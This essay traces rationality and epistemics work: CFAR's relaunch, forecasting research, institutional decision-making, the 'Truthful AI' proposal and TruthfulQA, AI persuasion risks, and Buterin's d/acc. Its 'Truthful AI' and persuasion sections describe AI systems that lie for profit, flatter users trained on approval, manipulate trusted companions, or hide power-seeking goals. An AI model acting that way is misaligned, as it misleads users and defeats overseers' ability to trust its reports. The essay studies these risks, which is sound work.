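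In 2025 Salamon largely conceded the critics' point. She wrote that she had been frightened about AI all the time, and had judged participants mostly by whether they might do good safety work, give money or spread the rationalist culture. She thought she had taken too little interest in people with other skills, and that she and her colleagues had claimed more authority than they deserved. Participants could presumably see whom the instructors admired, even if no one taught them a conclusion about AI.

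### Closure and relaunch

The COVID-19 pandemic stopped the workshops in 2020. In reply to the EA Forum question *How is it going with CFAR*, staff said they were on "sabbatical" and considering online classes. After a gap of nearly three years, CFAR advertised experimental workshops in Prague (*Applications are open for CFAR workshops in Prague this fall*). But it held no mainline workshop between 2022 and November 2025, according to its *November 2025 workshop pilot program*.

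The revival began in June 2025 with a small trial at a summer camp, which grew out of a plan to teach a few classes, according to *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* (Kingsley, 2025). That September, *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* announced two pilot workshops. It also announced a change of name, from "the" to "a" Center for Applied Rationality, because the staff no longer wanted to seem like the subject's only official home. CFAR ran the pilots in California and Texas that winter. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) announced another workshop for 30 September to 4 October 2026.

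About two-thirds of the teaching material is old, and the larger changes are in how CFAR treats people and what it promises them. Instructors now work part-time, so that their income and sense of purpose don't depend on CFAR's survival. In Questing, a popular exercise, participants take turns as a "hero" who works on whatever they like and a "sidekick" who helps as directed, in blocks of about ten minutes. Salamon no longer designs the workshops to recruit people for AI safety or asks anyone to make sacrifices for a distant payoff. She wants participants to try a technique because it makes sense to them, and worries that people who get used to deferring to instructors will be easier for a cult leader to exploit.

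As a result, CFAR has lost its old sales pitch. Salamon said in late 2025 that CFAR had no proven way to support itself, and that she would close it rather than return to the old approach. Some former colleagues doubted that it should have reopened. Duncan Sabien, once its curriculum director, opposed the relaunch in strong terms.

### Training and AI tools

Salamon's 2016 theory resembles the later case for AI for epistemics, since both treat bad thinking as a main obstacle to handling AI safely. But Finnveden and Forethought base their case on what AI has newly made possible, not on disappointing workshops, so calling their tools a successor to CFAR would overstate the connection.

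One advocate of automating everyday decisions argued that training people to think much better is very hard, while sending them to a website for advice is easy. A donor to the revived CFAR thought rationality training and AI could complement each other, and suggested using AI to help people make rough estimates and to mediate disagreements in the style of double crux.

Software could reach more people than workshops. About 1,900 guests have attended CFAR programmes of four and a half days or longer, and a modestly successful app might gain more users than that in a week. Software would also be easier to test, since a developer can withhold a new feature from half its users for a month without asking anyone to put off a workshop for a year. But Salamon's worry about deference applies at least as strongly to a website that people consult for answers. A workshop participant who learns to run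 a premortem can do it without CFAR, whereas someone who only follows a tool's advice may be no better at noticing when it is wrong.

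## Improving institutional decision-making as a cause

CFAR worked on individuals, but in 2017, 80,000 Hours began recommending work on the institutions that make a society's biggest decisions, such as governments and intelligence agencies. In the original profile of the problem, *Improving institutional decision-making* (2017), Jess Whittlestone pointed out that these institutions look much like the ones that failed in the two world wars, although the worst disasters they now have to prevent are far larger.

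80,000 Hours' *New problem profile* (2017) opened with the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003. US intelligence agencies had judged it "highly probable" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Policymakers treated this as close to certainty, though the phrase could also have meant 70 or 80 per cent. They also didn't think hard about what would follow if the agencies were wrong. Whittlestone also mentioned a less innocent explanation, that the government had already decided to invade and that this decision shaped the intelligence.

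These explanations imply different remedies. A clear probability would have helped leaders who had misread a vague phrase, but leaders who wanted a war might still have started one if told the probability was 70 per cent. Whittlestone hoped to change institutions' incentives as well as their methods. However, the techniques with the best evidence mainly help people who already want an accurate answer.

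### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

80,000 Hours compares problems by how much is at stake (scale), how few people work on them (neglectedness) and how far extra work would go (tractability). *La Epistémica y la Toma de Decisiones Institucional*, a Spanish translation of a later version of the profile, has an estimate for each:

- Making important institutional decisions almost as good as humans can make them would raise the expected value of the future (its value averaged over the ways it might go) by perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent.
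- Between 100 and 1,000 people worked full-time on the most promising approaches.
- Doubling the effort would take the world about 1 per cent of the way.

If each step of progress is worth the same, doubling the effort would therefore raise the future's expected value by 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. Longtermists think the future could contain so much value that even an increase this small would justify several hundred careers. But nobody had measured either quantity in that calculation, and 80,000 Hours dropped both when it rewrote the profile.

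Many more people work on improving decisions in general. Psychologists and economists study how people make them, and the British government spends heavily on management consultants. 80,000 Hours thought that hardly anyone was testing techniques rigorously or bringing the best ones to the most influential institutions. Scenario analysis, for example, asks planners to imagine several different futures so that they don't become overconfident about one. Researchers had written thousands of articles about such methods, but the first experiment on whether scenario analysis made predictions more accurate appeared only in 2005, and it found that it didn't.

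Other techniques on the list were more promising or had never been properly tested. In the Delphi method, members of a group answer questions over several rounds until they approach a consensus. Intelligence analysts use "structured analytic techniques", such as checking key assumptions, but researchers had tested few of these against a control group. Prediction markets let people bet on events, so prices reflect what bettors collectively expect. American gambling law, however, made real-money markets difficult to run.

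Calibration training teaches people to match their confidence to their record, so that claims they are 70 per cent sure of turn out true about 70 per cent of the time. Hubbard Decision Research, a consultancy that offers the training, taught more than 1,000 people and found that 80 per cent were perfectly calibrated after five exercises. But most such exercises use trivia questions, so this doesn't show that the training improves judgments about matters such as a foreign army's intentions.

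80,000 Hours wanted people to test these techniques, invent new ones, get institutions to use the best, and raise money for this work. It also suggested promoting good judgement in public, citing CFAR's Julia Galef as an example. The cause seemed especially suitable for people unsure which problem mattered most, since better decisions would help with almost all of them, including problems nobody had noticed yet. But someone mainly worried about one problem, such as climate change, would usually do more by working on it directly.

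### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In research published in 2005, he asked political experts in 1988 to estimate the chances of events over the next five years, such as a peaceful end to apartheid or a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance.

In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a forecasting tournament in which research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. It randomly assigned some to take a short course in probabilistic reasoning, and some to discuss the questions in teams rather than forecast alone. The project then combined the volunteers' forecasts into the ones it submitted.

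The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. An event that happens counts as 1 and an event that doesn't counts as 0. Suppose a forecaster gives a ceasefire an 80 per cent chance of lasting until December, and a prime minister a 30 per cent chance of resigning by then. The ceasefire lasts and the prime minister stays:

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
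|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire lasts | 0.8 | 1 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Prime minister resigns | 0.3 | 0 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

The forecaster's Brier score is the average, 0.065. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything gets 0.25. (Tetlock's team added the errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles these figures.)

The score also rewards honesty. Someone who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70 per cent (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), but 0.30 if they report certainty. Nobody can score the phrase "highly probable", so an analyst who writes it faces no such penalty.

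The Good Judgment Project won the forecasting tournament. In a 2015 paper that 80,000 Hours cites, Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years. Participants who received training or worked in teams were more accurate, and because the project had assigned people to these conditions at random, the training and teamwork probably caused the improvement. Forecasting skill was also fairly consistent over time, which suggests that the best forecasters weren't just lucky. But the participants knew more about politics and scored higher on intelligence tests than most people, so the training might work differently on an ordinary group of officials.

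Each year, the project named roughly the top 2 per cent of its forecasters "superforecasters" and had them work together. 80,000 Hours' rewritten profile, *Improving decision making in key institutions*, reports that the best forecasters combined many kinds of information instead of relying on a few studies or extending a single trend. Their pooled predictions also tended to beat the best individual's.

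Pooling forecasts helps partly because the squared error of a simple average is never higher than the forecasters' average squared error. If two people give an event chances of 90 and 50 per cent and it doesn't happen, their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53. The average of their forecasts, 70 per cent, has a squared error of 0.49. Beating the best individual is harder and usually requires people who know different things or make different mistakes.

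These results are strong evidence that people can learn to forecast better, at least on clear questions about the near future. 80,000 Hours considers it unproven that anyone can do much better than chance on vaguer questions or on events more than a few years away. It also knows little about the extent to which better forecasts improve decisions in large institutions. The tournament did not test this, since nobody in it had to act on a forecast, persuade a minister to read one or take the blame for a bad one.

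Many important policy questions have no objective answer to score responses against. IARPA's CREATE programme and Tetlock's project "Making Conversations Smarter, Faster" both looked for ways to judge reasoning on such questions. Forethought later identified the same difficulty in checking AI tools.

### The Effective Institutions Project

Ian David Moss, a consultant to foundations and government agencies, started a Facebook group on institutional decision-making in 2018. It had nearly 900 members by 2020, when Moss, Vicky Clayton and Laura Green announced a working group to turn the interest into a field. The three defined the cause as improving "both the technical quality and EA alignment" of the most important decisions made by the most important institutions. Improving "EA alignment" meant bringing an institution's goals closer to those of effective altruists.

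An institution can meet one half of that definition without the other, since better forecasting also helps it pursue bad aims. Changing the aims avoids this problem but is much more political, and officials may resist outsiders' values even if they would welcome a forecasting course.

A commenter suggested clearer names, such as "good governance", and thought the definition focused too much on decisions and too little on institutions. Moss defended the emphasis on decisions by saying that the dozens of organisations he had seen inside over two decades had career tracks and training for strategy, operations and evaluation, but almost none for decision-making. The group didn't want to compete with CFAR on individual decisions, though he counted CFAR as part of the group's wider community.

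The group, made up entirely of volunteers, planned to rank the world's institutions by importance, review which interventions worked, write a research agenda, build a directory of resources and connect people already in the field. It hoped that by the end of 2021 it could recommend where to direct effort. It admitted that it didn't yet know whether any intervention could reliably make a difference at scale.

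The group's lack of money and lack of results reinforced each other. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021) records that the group asked for $70,000, mostly to pay for Moss's time, and received $20,417. The fund's managers set an unusually high bar because a weak early effort could put off better people or crowd out better projects. They found the group hard to assess because it had published so little, and they attributed this largely to its reliance on volunteers. They also suspected a cultural gap between themselves and people interested in institutions, who drew on different ideas and professional networks. By July 2022 the group, now called the Effective Institutions Project, had received a little over $45,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum.

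The smaller grant paid for work on ranking institutions. The Effective Institutions Project's *A landscape analysis of institutional improvement* started with a list of 1,207 candidates. The team asked 30 experts for nominations and wrote profiles of 41 institutions. The experts included Carl Shulman and Luke Muehlhauser, who had both worked on earlier versions of these ideas. The team then estimated how much a large, well-designed programme at each institution might improve people's wellbeing over ten years and reduce existential risk over a hundred. Even before ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI companies, DeepMind and OpenAI came in the top ten on both measures, alongside the US National Security Council and the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party.

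The project estimated that spending $100 million a year might save the equivalent of 4 to 30 million lives in a decade, or eliminate up to a tenth of all existential risk over a century. It asked readers not to take these numbers literally. The model had more than 1,700 variables and the study took 250 to 300 hours, or at most about ten minutes per variable. The ranking may still be useful for deciding where to look first, but the figures describe a hypothetical programme, so a funder couldn't use them to judge whether the project itself was achieving anything.

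The project then moved heavily into AI governance. In a message published in Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, it said this had been a core focus since the project's founding in 2021 and now received most of its resources. AI governance wasn't among the five initiatives that Moss and his co-founders had announced, so "core focus" may partly reflect hindsight, though the ranking was an early sign of the shift.

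The Effective Institutions Project later held a workshop for AI funders with the forecasting platform Metaculus and the AI Objectives Institute. The participants planned to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024. The project also received $400,000 over two years for its AI governance work, according to Open Philanthropy's *Effective Institutions Project AI governance work*. That was nearly twenty times the Infrastructure Fund's first grant, but the project was still raising money for 2025.

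### From institutional reform to AI tools

80,000 Hours had meanwhile become less sure of its advice. It had once called the cause a "second-highest priority area", just below its top four, according to the EA Forum. By March 2023 it had rewritten the profile. The editor, posting as ardenlk in *ardenlk's Shortform*, thought the old version had confidently promoted forecasting, structured analytic techniques and behavioural science when people who had studied the question disagreed about what to do. In the new version, 80,000 Hours also covers corporate governance and voting reform, and says it doesn't know which approach is best. The editor also cut the opening about Iraq, which "felt a bit unrealistic".

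In 2025, 80,000 Hours published a separate profile on using AI to improve societal decision-making. The older profile still has its own page, and 80,000 Hours refers readers to it for the broader case, noting that it predates generative AI. The comparison below uses the older profile as it stood before the rewrite.

| | Institutional decision-making (2017) | AI for societal decision-making (2025) |
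|---|---|---|
| Problem | Officials make high-stakes decisions with poor judgement, weak methods and bad incentives | People misunderstand events or fail to cooperate while AI raises the stakes |
| Whose decisions | Governments, foundations and other powerful institutions | The same institutions, and society more widely |
| Who does the work | Researchers, civil servants, consultants and funders | Mainly founders and staff of projects that build AI tools, and people who help institutions use them |
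| Interventions | Forecasting methods, calibration training, prediction markets, tests of existing techniques | AI fact-checking, forecasting, negotiation and verification of agreements |
| Reason for urgency | Destructive technology is advancing faster than institutions improve | AI may force decisions within months, so the tools must arrive before the most dangerous systems |
| People | An estimated 100 to 1,000 already working full-time | A few hundred more wanted |
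| Rating | "Recommended" | "Sometimes recommended" |

In its older profile, 80,000 Hours treated AI as something for people to forecast. It complained that it could find only a handful of people working on systematic ways to forecast how fast AI would develop and what it would do. By 2025, AI had also become a way to make forecasts. The Effective Institutions Project brought AI into the cause differently, by trying to influence the institutions that govern it. A government could regulate AI well without an AI forecaster, and adopting an excellent one wouldn't guarantee good regulation.

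The largest change since 2017 is the deadline. Back then, it made sense to spend years running trials and then persuading one agency at a time to adopt the results. If the crucial decisions about AI are only a few years away, that approach is probably too slow, and a tool that officials can use immediately becomes much more attractive. It could also spare them from having to learn forecasting.

However, AI does much less about bureaucratic barriers, the obstacle that worried 80,000 Hours most in 2017. The old profile suggested that overcoming them might matter more than inventing better techniques, because organisations resist changes that take effort now for uncertain benefits later. Officials can ignore a chatbot's advice just as they can ignore a superforecaster's. Still, the AI profile recommends taking jobs in key institutions and teaching colleagues to use the tools, which is close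 to the original advice.

The lower rating reflects how new the field is. There are few jobs, so most people would need to start something themselves. 80,000 Hours also expects some of the work to achieve little or even do harm. In the EA Forum post announcing the profile, Zershaaneh wrote that 80,000 Hours would be excited to see hundreds more people take this path but didn't think it was a good option for everyone. 80,000 Hours says that Forethought is more optimistic about many more people joining the field, and that its own rating may be too low.

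At least one person has written about both the older cause and the later strategy. Lizka Vaintrob wrote a post on "disentangling" institutional decision-making, which the rewritten profile recommends. She later co-wrote Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*. The AI profile draws most heavily on that paper, and 80,000 Hours thanks her for helping with the profile.

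## Truthful AI as a public standard

In October 2021, *Truthful AI*, by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposed holding AI to a higher standard of truthfulness than people and sketched institutions that could enforce it. The group was based mostly at the University of Oxford, and Lukas Finnveden was one of the main authors. The acknowledgements include Luke Muehlhauser, Anna Salamon, Carl Shulman and Rohin Shah, so the group was in touch with people behind several earlier versions of the idea.

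### The fear of persuasive AI

Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (November 2020) had already described a related danger. It opens with Wei Dai's prediction that people will one day be able to type in any conclusion and a target audience, and get back the most convincing arguments for it. Kokotajlo thought people would also use such tools on themselves, to hold their existing beliefs more faithfully. Ideologies would then lose fewer members, and people who disagreed would find it harder to reason together.

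He predicted "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one", because he expected defences to improve too. But even a small decline could be dangerous, because a society that gets worse at noticing problems in general will also get worse at noticing problems with AI.

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) focused more on relationships than on short messages from strangers, which rarely change anyone's politics. Only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Friends and partners probably have far more influence, but they have limited time. An AI companion or assistant could spend hours a day with each of millions of people. It might earn their trust on everyday questions, where they can check the answers, and then keep that trust on questions where they can't.

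Companies could also train AI systems for persuasion fairly cheaply. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations, and people could report after each one whether they had changed their minds. Even a company that doesn't want to manipulate anyone might train its systems on customer approval and so teach them to tell people what they want to hear.

Barnes gave a 15 per cent chance that AI would be capable of highly competent persuasion at least a year before it could plan strategically over long periods, and 30 per cent each for a persuasive companion and a persuasive assistant. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers". Since 2024, researchers have measured AI persuasion much more directly. Barnes thought the threat was perhaps a tenth as large as that of misaligned AI, but still worth working on if the remedies were practical.

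One of those remedies was to train AI for truthfulness, which Evans and colleagues had already suggested, so Barnes's essay can't have prompted their proposal. Both drew on Shulman, whose ideas underlie much of the essay and whose feedback led Evans and colleagues to think harder about how truthfulness standards could go wrong.

### Truthful or honest?

An AI system is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. In symbols, for every statement S:

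- Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)
- Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)

An honest system that believes the Earth is flat will say so, even though the statement is false. A system with the same belief that says the Earth is round, because this earns more marks in a science quiz, is truthful but dishonest. No useful system will avoid every error, so in practice a "truthful" system is one that rarely states falsehoods. A system that says nothing is both honest and truthful, so developers also need to make systems informative.

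Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness over honesty as the public standard mainly because outsiders can check it. People usually care more about honesty in one another and forgive honest mistakes. But to catch a dishonest AI, an inspector has to know what it believes, and it isn't clear that a language model believes anything. If GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, could predict that a scientist would answer "yes" to a question and a layperson "no", it would be unclear which answer it believed.

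Requiring only honesty would also leave a loophole, which *Truthful AI* calls "strategic delusion". If training rewards a system both for honesty and for a profitable falsehood, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. A developer could even induce the belief on purpose. Systems with many parts raise a similar problem. A company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that colleagues know to be false, in which case the company has misled the public even though the spokesperson hasn't lied.

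*Truthful AI* defines an AI lie without mentioning intentions, as a false statement selected because it benefits the speaker, with little or no effort to make it true. An advertising system that learns which claims sell the most could therefore lie without understanding what a lie is. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) groups this with other definitions of AI deception that avoid attributing beliefs to machines, and warns that they may give up useful tools for analysis. One such tool might be the distinction between a system that makes a mistake and one that knows its claim is false, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about misaligned AI. *Truthful AI* does still suggest testing for honesty as part of certification.

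### Why ask more of AI than of people?

Human liars face several deterrents that don't carry over well to machines. Laws against fraud and perjury often require an intention to deceive. The law could punish whoever deployed an AI system that lied, but it might be hard to show that they wanted it to lie. Human liars also risk their reputation among friends, a risk a chatbot doesn't face. Finally, someone who wants to deceive millions of people usually needs helpers, any of whom might reveal the deception, but with AI the same person may need only software and computing power.

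High standards of truthfulness may also be easier to impose on AI than on people. Developers might eventually build systems that can't lie even when their owners tell them to. Recording everything a person says would be intolerable, but recording what a commercial chatbot says is much easier to accept. Free speech and privacy give people some claim to a right to lie, which AI systems don't obviously share.

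The last point is weaker than it looks, because people use AI to speak for them. A personal assistant that has to be truthful could reveal its owner's secrets. Evans and colleagues would let it refuse to answer, as long as it refuses consistently enough that a refusal reveals nothing. They would also allow a few controlled exceptions, such as undercover police work with a court order.

### One false medical claim

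*Truthful AI* proposes a rule against negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognise as such. A ban on every falsehood would be unfair, since nobody always knows what is true. A certifier would test systems before release, and an adjudicator would judge disputed statements afterwards.

Suppose an online pharmacy's AI assistant tells a customer, "This antibiotic will cure your flu." Antibiotics don't work against viruses, so the claim is false. With imaginary numbers, the case might go like this:

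1. **Certification.** Before release, a certifier puts thousands of health questions to the assistant and searches for its worst answers. The assistant passes because few of the questions concern antibiotics and flu.
2. **Complaint.** The customer reports the statement, and the adjudicator obtains a record of the conversation.
3. **Interpretation.** The adjudicator estimates that 90 per cent of listeners would take the claim to be about flu itself, and 10 per cent would take it to be about a bacterial infection that can follow.
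4. **Accuracy.** Experts score the two readings at 0.01 and 0.5, where 1 is fully accurate. The weighted score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059.
5. **Negligence.** A panel of other AI systems, which the adjudicator keeps as a benchmark, gives the claim 0.095. The threshold is 0.2. Both scores are below it, so the claim is a negligent falsehood.
6. **Responsibility.** The developer is at fault if it trained the assistant carelessly, and the pharmacy is at fault if it told the assistant to push antibiotics. The assistant could lose its certificate.

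The benchmark protects a developer whose system made a reasonable mistake. Suppose an assistant says that a drug doesn't cause headaches, and a week later doctors discover that it does. The experts would now give the claim a low score, but benchmark systems limited to the information available at the time of the claim would give it a high one. The adjudicator doesn't consider what this particular assistant could have known, because if it did, companies could escape blame by deploying weak systems.

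Certifiers would also have to decide how much worse a completely false statement is than a half-truth. *Truthful AI* suggests a penalty of (1 − accuracy)^a, where a higher a makes severe falsehoods count more relative to mild ones. With a = 1, five half-truths with an accuracy of 0.8 count as much as one completely false statement. With a = 3, it takes 125.

The customer can also question the assistant, which "Truthful AI" calls truthfulness amplification. For example, the customer can ask, "Would I change my mind if I researched this for a day?" An assistant that has misled the customer would find this hard to dodge without admitting the problem or telling another checkable falsehood. The method depends on the customer suspecting something and on the assistant's ability to predict what a day's research would turn up.

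The scheme is weakest on claims with caveats. *Truthful AI* would let an AI system state almost any view if it expressed enough doubt, so the assistant could say that antibiotics seem to help with flu although nearly all doctors disagree. This keeps unpopular ideas in circulation, and some of them will turn out to be right. In mid-2020, for example, a strict adjudicator might have penalised a health agency's chatbot for saying that COVID-19 was airborne. But a frightened patient may hear the advice and ignore the caveat. *Truthful AI* acknowledges that expressing doubt might not protect everyone from a skilled deceiver, and suggests that systems might also have to state the consensus whenever they contradict it.

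The adjudicator also has to understand each subject at least as well as the AI systems it judges. In 2021 a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost any question, but "Truthful AI" predicted that this would probably change. If an adjudicator can't follow a claim, it must either punish the system for making it and lose the benefit of the system's knowledge, or accept the claim and leave the system free to lie.

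### Training for truth, and TruthfulQA

GPT-3 learned to predict the next word in human-written text, so it also learned people's mistakes. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. In other answers, it repeated the claims that people use only 10 per cent of their brains and that cold weather shows global warming to be a hoax. Evans and colleagues argued that training a larger model in the same way wouldn't eliminate such answers, because the training rewards imitating human text, including the popular myths in it.

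The examples come from TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans also published in 2021. It has 817 questions, in areas such as health, law and finance, that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3 with a helpful prompt, answered 58 per cent of them truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on most other tests. The researchers chose questions that a model imitating human writing was likely to get wrong, so these scores don't show how often GPT-3 said false things in ordinary use.

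*Truthful AI* suggested several remedies. Developers could train models on more accurate texts, have them look up facts in reliable sources, or pay people to reward true answers and penalise false ones. The paper warned that rewards could also make models less truthful. A system rewarded for clicks might learn to write false headlines because they attract the most clicks, even if neither its owner nor its developer wanted it to lie.

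For claims too difficult for people to judge alone, *Truthful AI* proposed giving human judges AI help. Developers would train each new system to imitate the verdicts of a person assisted by many copies of the previous one. If this worked, each generation could supervise a slightly more capable successor. However, an error shared by the person and all the copies could pass to later systems. The paper also expressed hope for something like a lie detector, which would compare a system's statements with its internal states. This would catch dishonesty, but not false statements that the system believed.

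TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since trained models heavily on human feedback, and current chatbots rarely repeat the superstition about broken mirrors. The questions and answers have been online since 2021, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could pick most of the right answers in the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, and the test's creators released an improved version. The finding about size still shows that making a model more capable doesn't make it more truthful if its training rewards something else.

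### Why longtermists cared

The EA Forum post *Truthful AI*, which announced the paper, gives two longtermist reasons for the work. The first is that society might have limited time to set standards for what AI systems say, and higher standards could improve people's understanding and help them coordinate. The second is that working on truthfulness is good practice for the harder problem of avoiding catastrophe from AI, because it is a more concrete problem with a similar structure.

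*Truthful AI* argued for setting standards early because the core of the first ones might persist for decades, much like a constitution, while AI came to produce a large share of the world's communication. Reformers could also expect less resistance in 2021 than later, because few powerful companies or politicians yet had a stake in what chatbots said.

Evans and colleagues doubted that customer demand would be enough to make companies build truthful AI. Customers can't pay to avoid falsehoods they don't detect, and much of the benefit of a trustworthy system goes to people who never bought it. Evans and colleagues compared lying to corruption, which is still common in many countries even though customers would presumably rather deal with honest firms.

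The argument from practice is more persuasive. People can't judge unaided whether AI is truthful about subjects beyond human understanding or whether superhuman AI is acting safely, so researchers face much the same difficulty with both. Statements are easier to monitor than actions, however. A human reader or a simple program can check many sentences, but may be unable to check whether an AI system is running a power grid safely.

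A robustly truthful AI could also help with safety directly. Developers could ask it, "Is there any situation where you would knowingly do something I'd disapprove of?" A system that was waiting for a chance to seize power would have to refuse, confess or lie. But developers can train a system to answer truthfully only where they can tell right answers from wrong ones, and they can't check its answers about hidden goals. *Truthful AI* acknowledges that truthfulness would not avoid the main difficulties of alignment.

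Open Philanthropy made the same connection in its 2021 request for research on truthful and honest AI, which Evans wrote with advice from Shah, Cotton-Barratt and others. The request sought better definitions, new tests, and ways to make models more truthful without making them less useful. It suggested training a model to translate German, Spanish and French into English, then training it to answer questions honestly about the German and Spanish. If the model also answered honestly about the French, that would be some evidence that honesty carries over to subjects the honesty training didn't cover. Developers will need it to carry over if AI gives answers that they can't check.

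### Who decides what is true?

A government that wanted to censor its critics would have an obvious reason to seek control of an institution that decides which statements count as true. Evans and colleagues raised this danger themselves, and mentioned the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Politicians might appoint sympathetic adjudicators, whose early rulings would become precedents or training data for later ones. The rules would bind only AI, but Evans and colleagues worried that they could spread to human speech, for instance if people needed their AI assistants to vouch for what they said.

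A commenter on the *Truthful AI* post thought that fact-checkers already judged claims inconsistently. PolitiFact had rated Donald Trump's claim that there were "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot as false, but Joe Biden's claim that people vaccinated against the coronavirus "cannot spread it to you" as half true. Taken literally, both claims were false because there were exceptions, and the commenter saw no good reason to read Trump strictly and Biden loosely. Allowing any claim that carries a caveat wouldn't solve this either, because partisans also disagree about which claims are controversial enough to need one.

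Another participant replied that more precise rules for interpreting statements would leave less room for bias, and that "whatsoever" made Trump's claim somewhat worse. The commenter answered that "cannot" is also a strong word, since it rules out even the possibility. They didn't agree on two short sentences, even with the evidence in front of them, which suggests that an adjudicator would struggle to judge millions of statements.

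*Truthful AI* proposed several safeguards but did not claim that any would be sufficient. Adjudicators should rely on evidence rather than precedent, publish their reasons in at least some cases and keep reviewing their decisions. Standards could be optional, with developers seeking a certificate only if customers valued it, or compulsory for an app store, an industry or a whole country. Having several evaluators might make it harder for one group to control what counts as true, but it would also create more chances for someone to capture one of them. The paper therefore suggested decentralised bodies, perhaps modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets, as an alternative.

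An American policy now allows a partial test of these ideas. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars them from favouring "ideological dogmas", which the order says include diversity, equity and inclusion. The order doesn't cite the Oxford paper, and its demand for truthful answers is too general to suggest that the paper influenced it.

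A company can avoid the standard by not selling to the government. This protects other customers, who can still buy models that don't comply with the order. It protects them less if a company that wants federal contracts finds it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate version. Being able to opt out also doesn't make the standard neutral. A government that names one side's ideas as its example of dogma has taken a position in a political dispute, which is close to what "Truthful AI" warned about.

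The order does not provide for competing evaluators. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on the order and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance relies mostly on contract terms, documents from the seller and a way for users to report bad answers. It is much lighter than the Oxford scheme, and it limits the scope for day-to-day censorship because no official has to rule on each disputed statement. However, the agencies are not independent evaluators, because they all apply one White House policy. A company accused of breaking the rules would have to argue its case to the agency that could cancel its contract, without a benchmark like the one in the flu example to show that its answer had been reasonable.

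## Information defense in defensive accelerationism

*Truthful AI* left open who could safely judge what counts as true. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, would prefer not to have such a judge. In November 2023 he proposed developing protective technologies that don't rely on a central authority. These include what he called info-defense, tools that help large groups of people tell true claims from false ones.

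### A reply to Andreessen

A month earlier, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto calling for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for markets to build it. Buterin replied in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay of about 10,000 words (Fortune, 2023). He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it by even a decade could do great harm, but he didn't expect people pursuing profit to develop the right technologies. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed agreements to protect it, and solar panels improved because decades of worry about the climate brought in engineers and money. He also treated AI as a special case, since it might overtake human intelligence and could then kill everyone.

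He called his programme d/acc. The "acc" comes from effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology in general to advance faster, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

Buterin's main claim is that some technologies make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to protect them. Protection saves lives directly, and he thinks it also helps people stay free. Switzerland could give its cantons so much power partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Similarly, a country that can make vaccines quickly has less reason to pursue people for spreading a disease, and people with good tools for spotting falsehoods have less reason to fight over censorship.

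In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) admired Buterin's essay but doubted that anyone could sort technologies neatly into offensive and defensive. He observed that countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive, and that a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine, though this doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. Buterin had already conceded that some cases would be unclear, as with the idea of freedom. That is a reasonable defence of a general outlook, but it's less help to a funder deciding whether to pay for, say, an AI forecaster that armies could also use.

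Buterin told effective altruists that d/acc was "a re-branding" of differential technology development, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He also thanked Nate Soares of MIRI and Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety, for comments on the essay.

The new emphasis came from Vitalik Buterin's distrust of plans that give a small group great power in the hope that it will behave well. He had run nine Twitter polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI monopolised by one group or delayed by ten years for everyone, and delay won every time. Nielsen pointed out that people who follow the founder of a decentralised currency are likely to dislike central control, so the polls are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

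### Who is the attacker?

Buterin divided defense into four kinds. He separated physical threats by size and digital threats by how hard it is to agree, even in principle, on who the attacker is.

| Kind | What sets it apart | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Large objects | Infrastructure that survives a war, local supplies |
| Biological | Microscopic threats | Air filters, fast vaccines, early detection of outbreaks |
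| Cyber | Easy to agree on the attacker | Secure phones, cryptography |
| Information | Hard to agree on the attacker | Community Notes, prediction markets |

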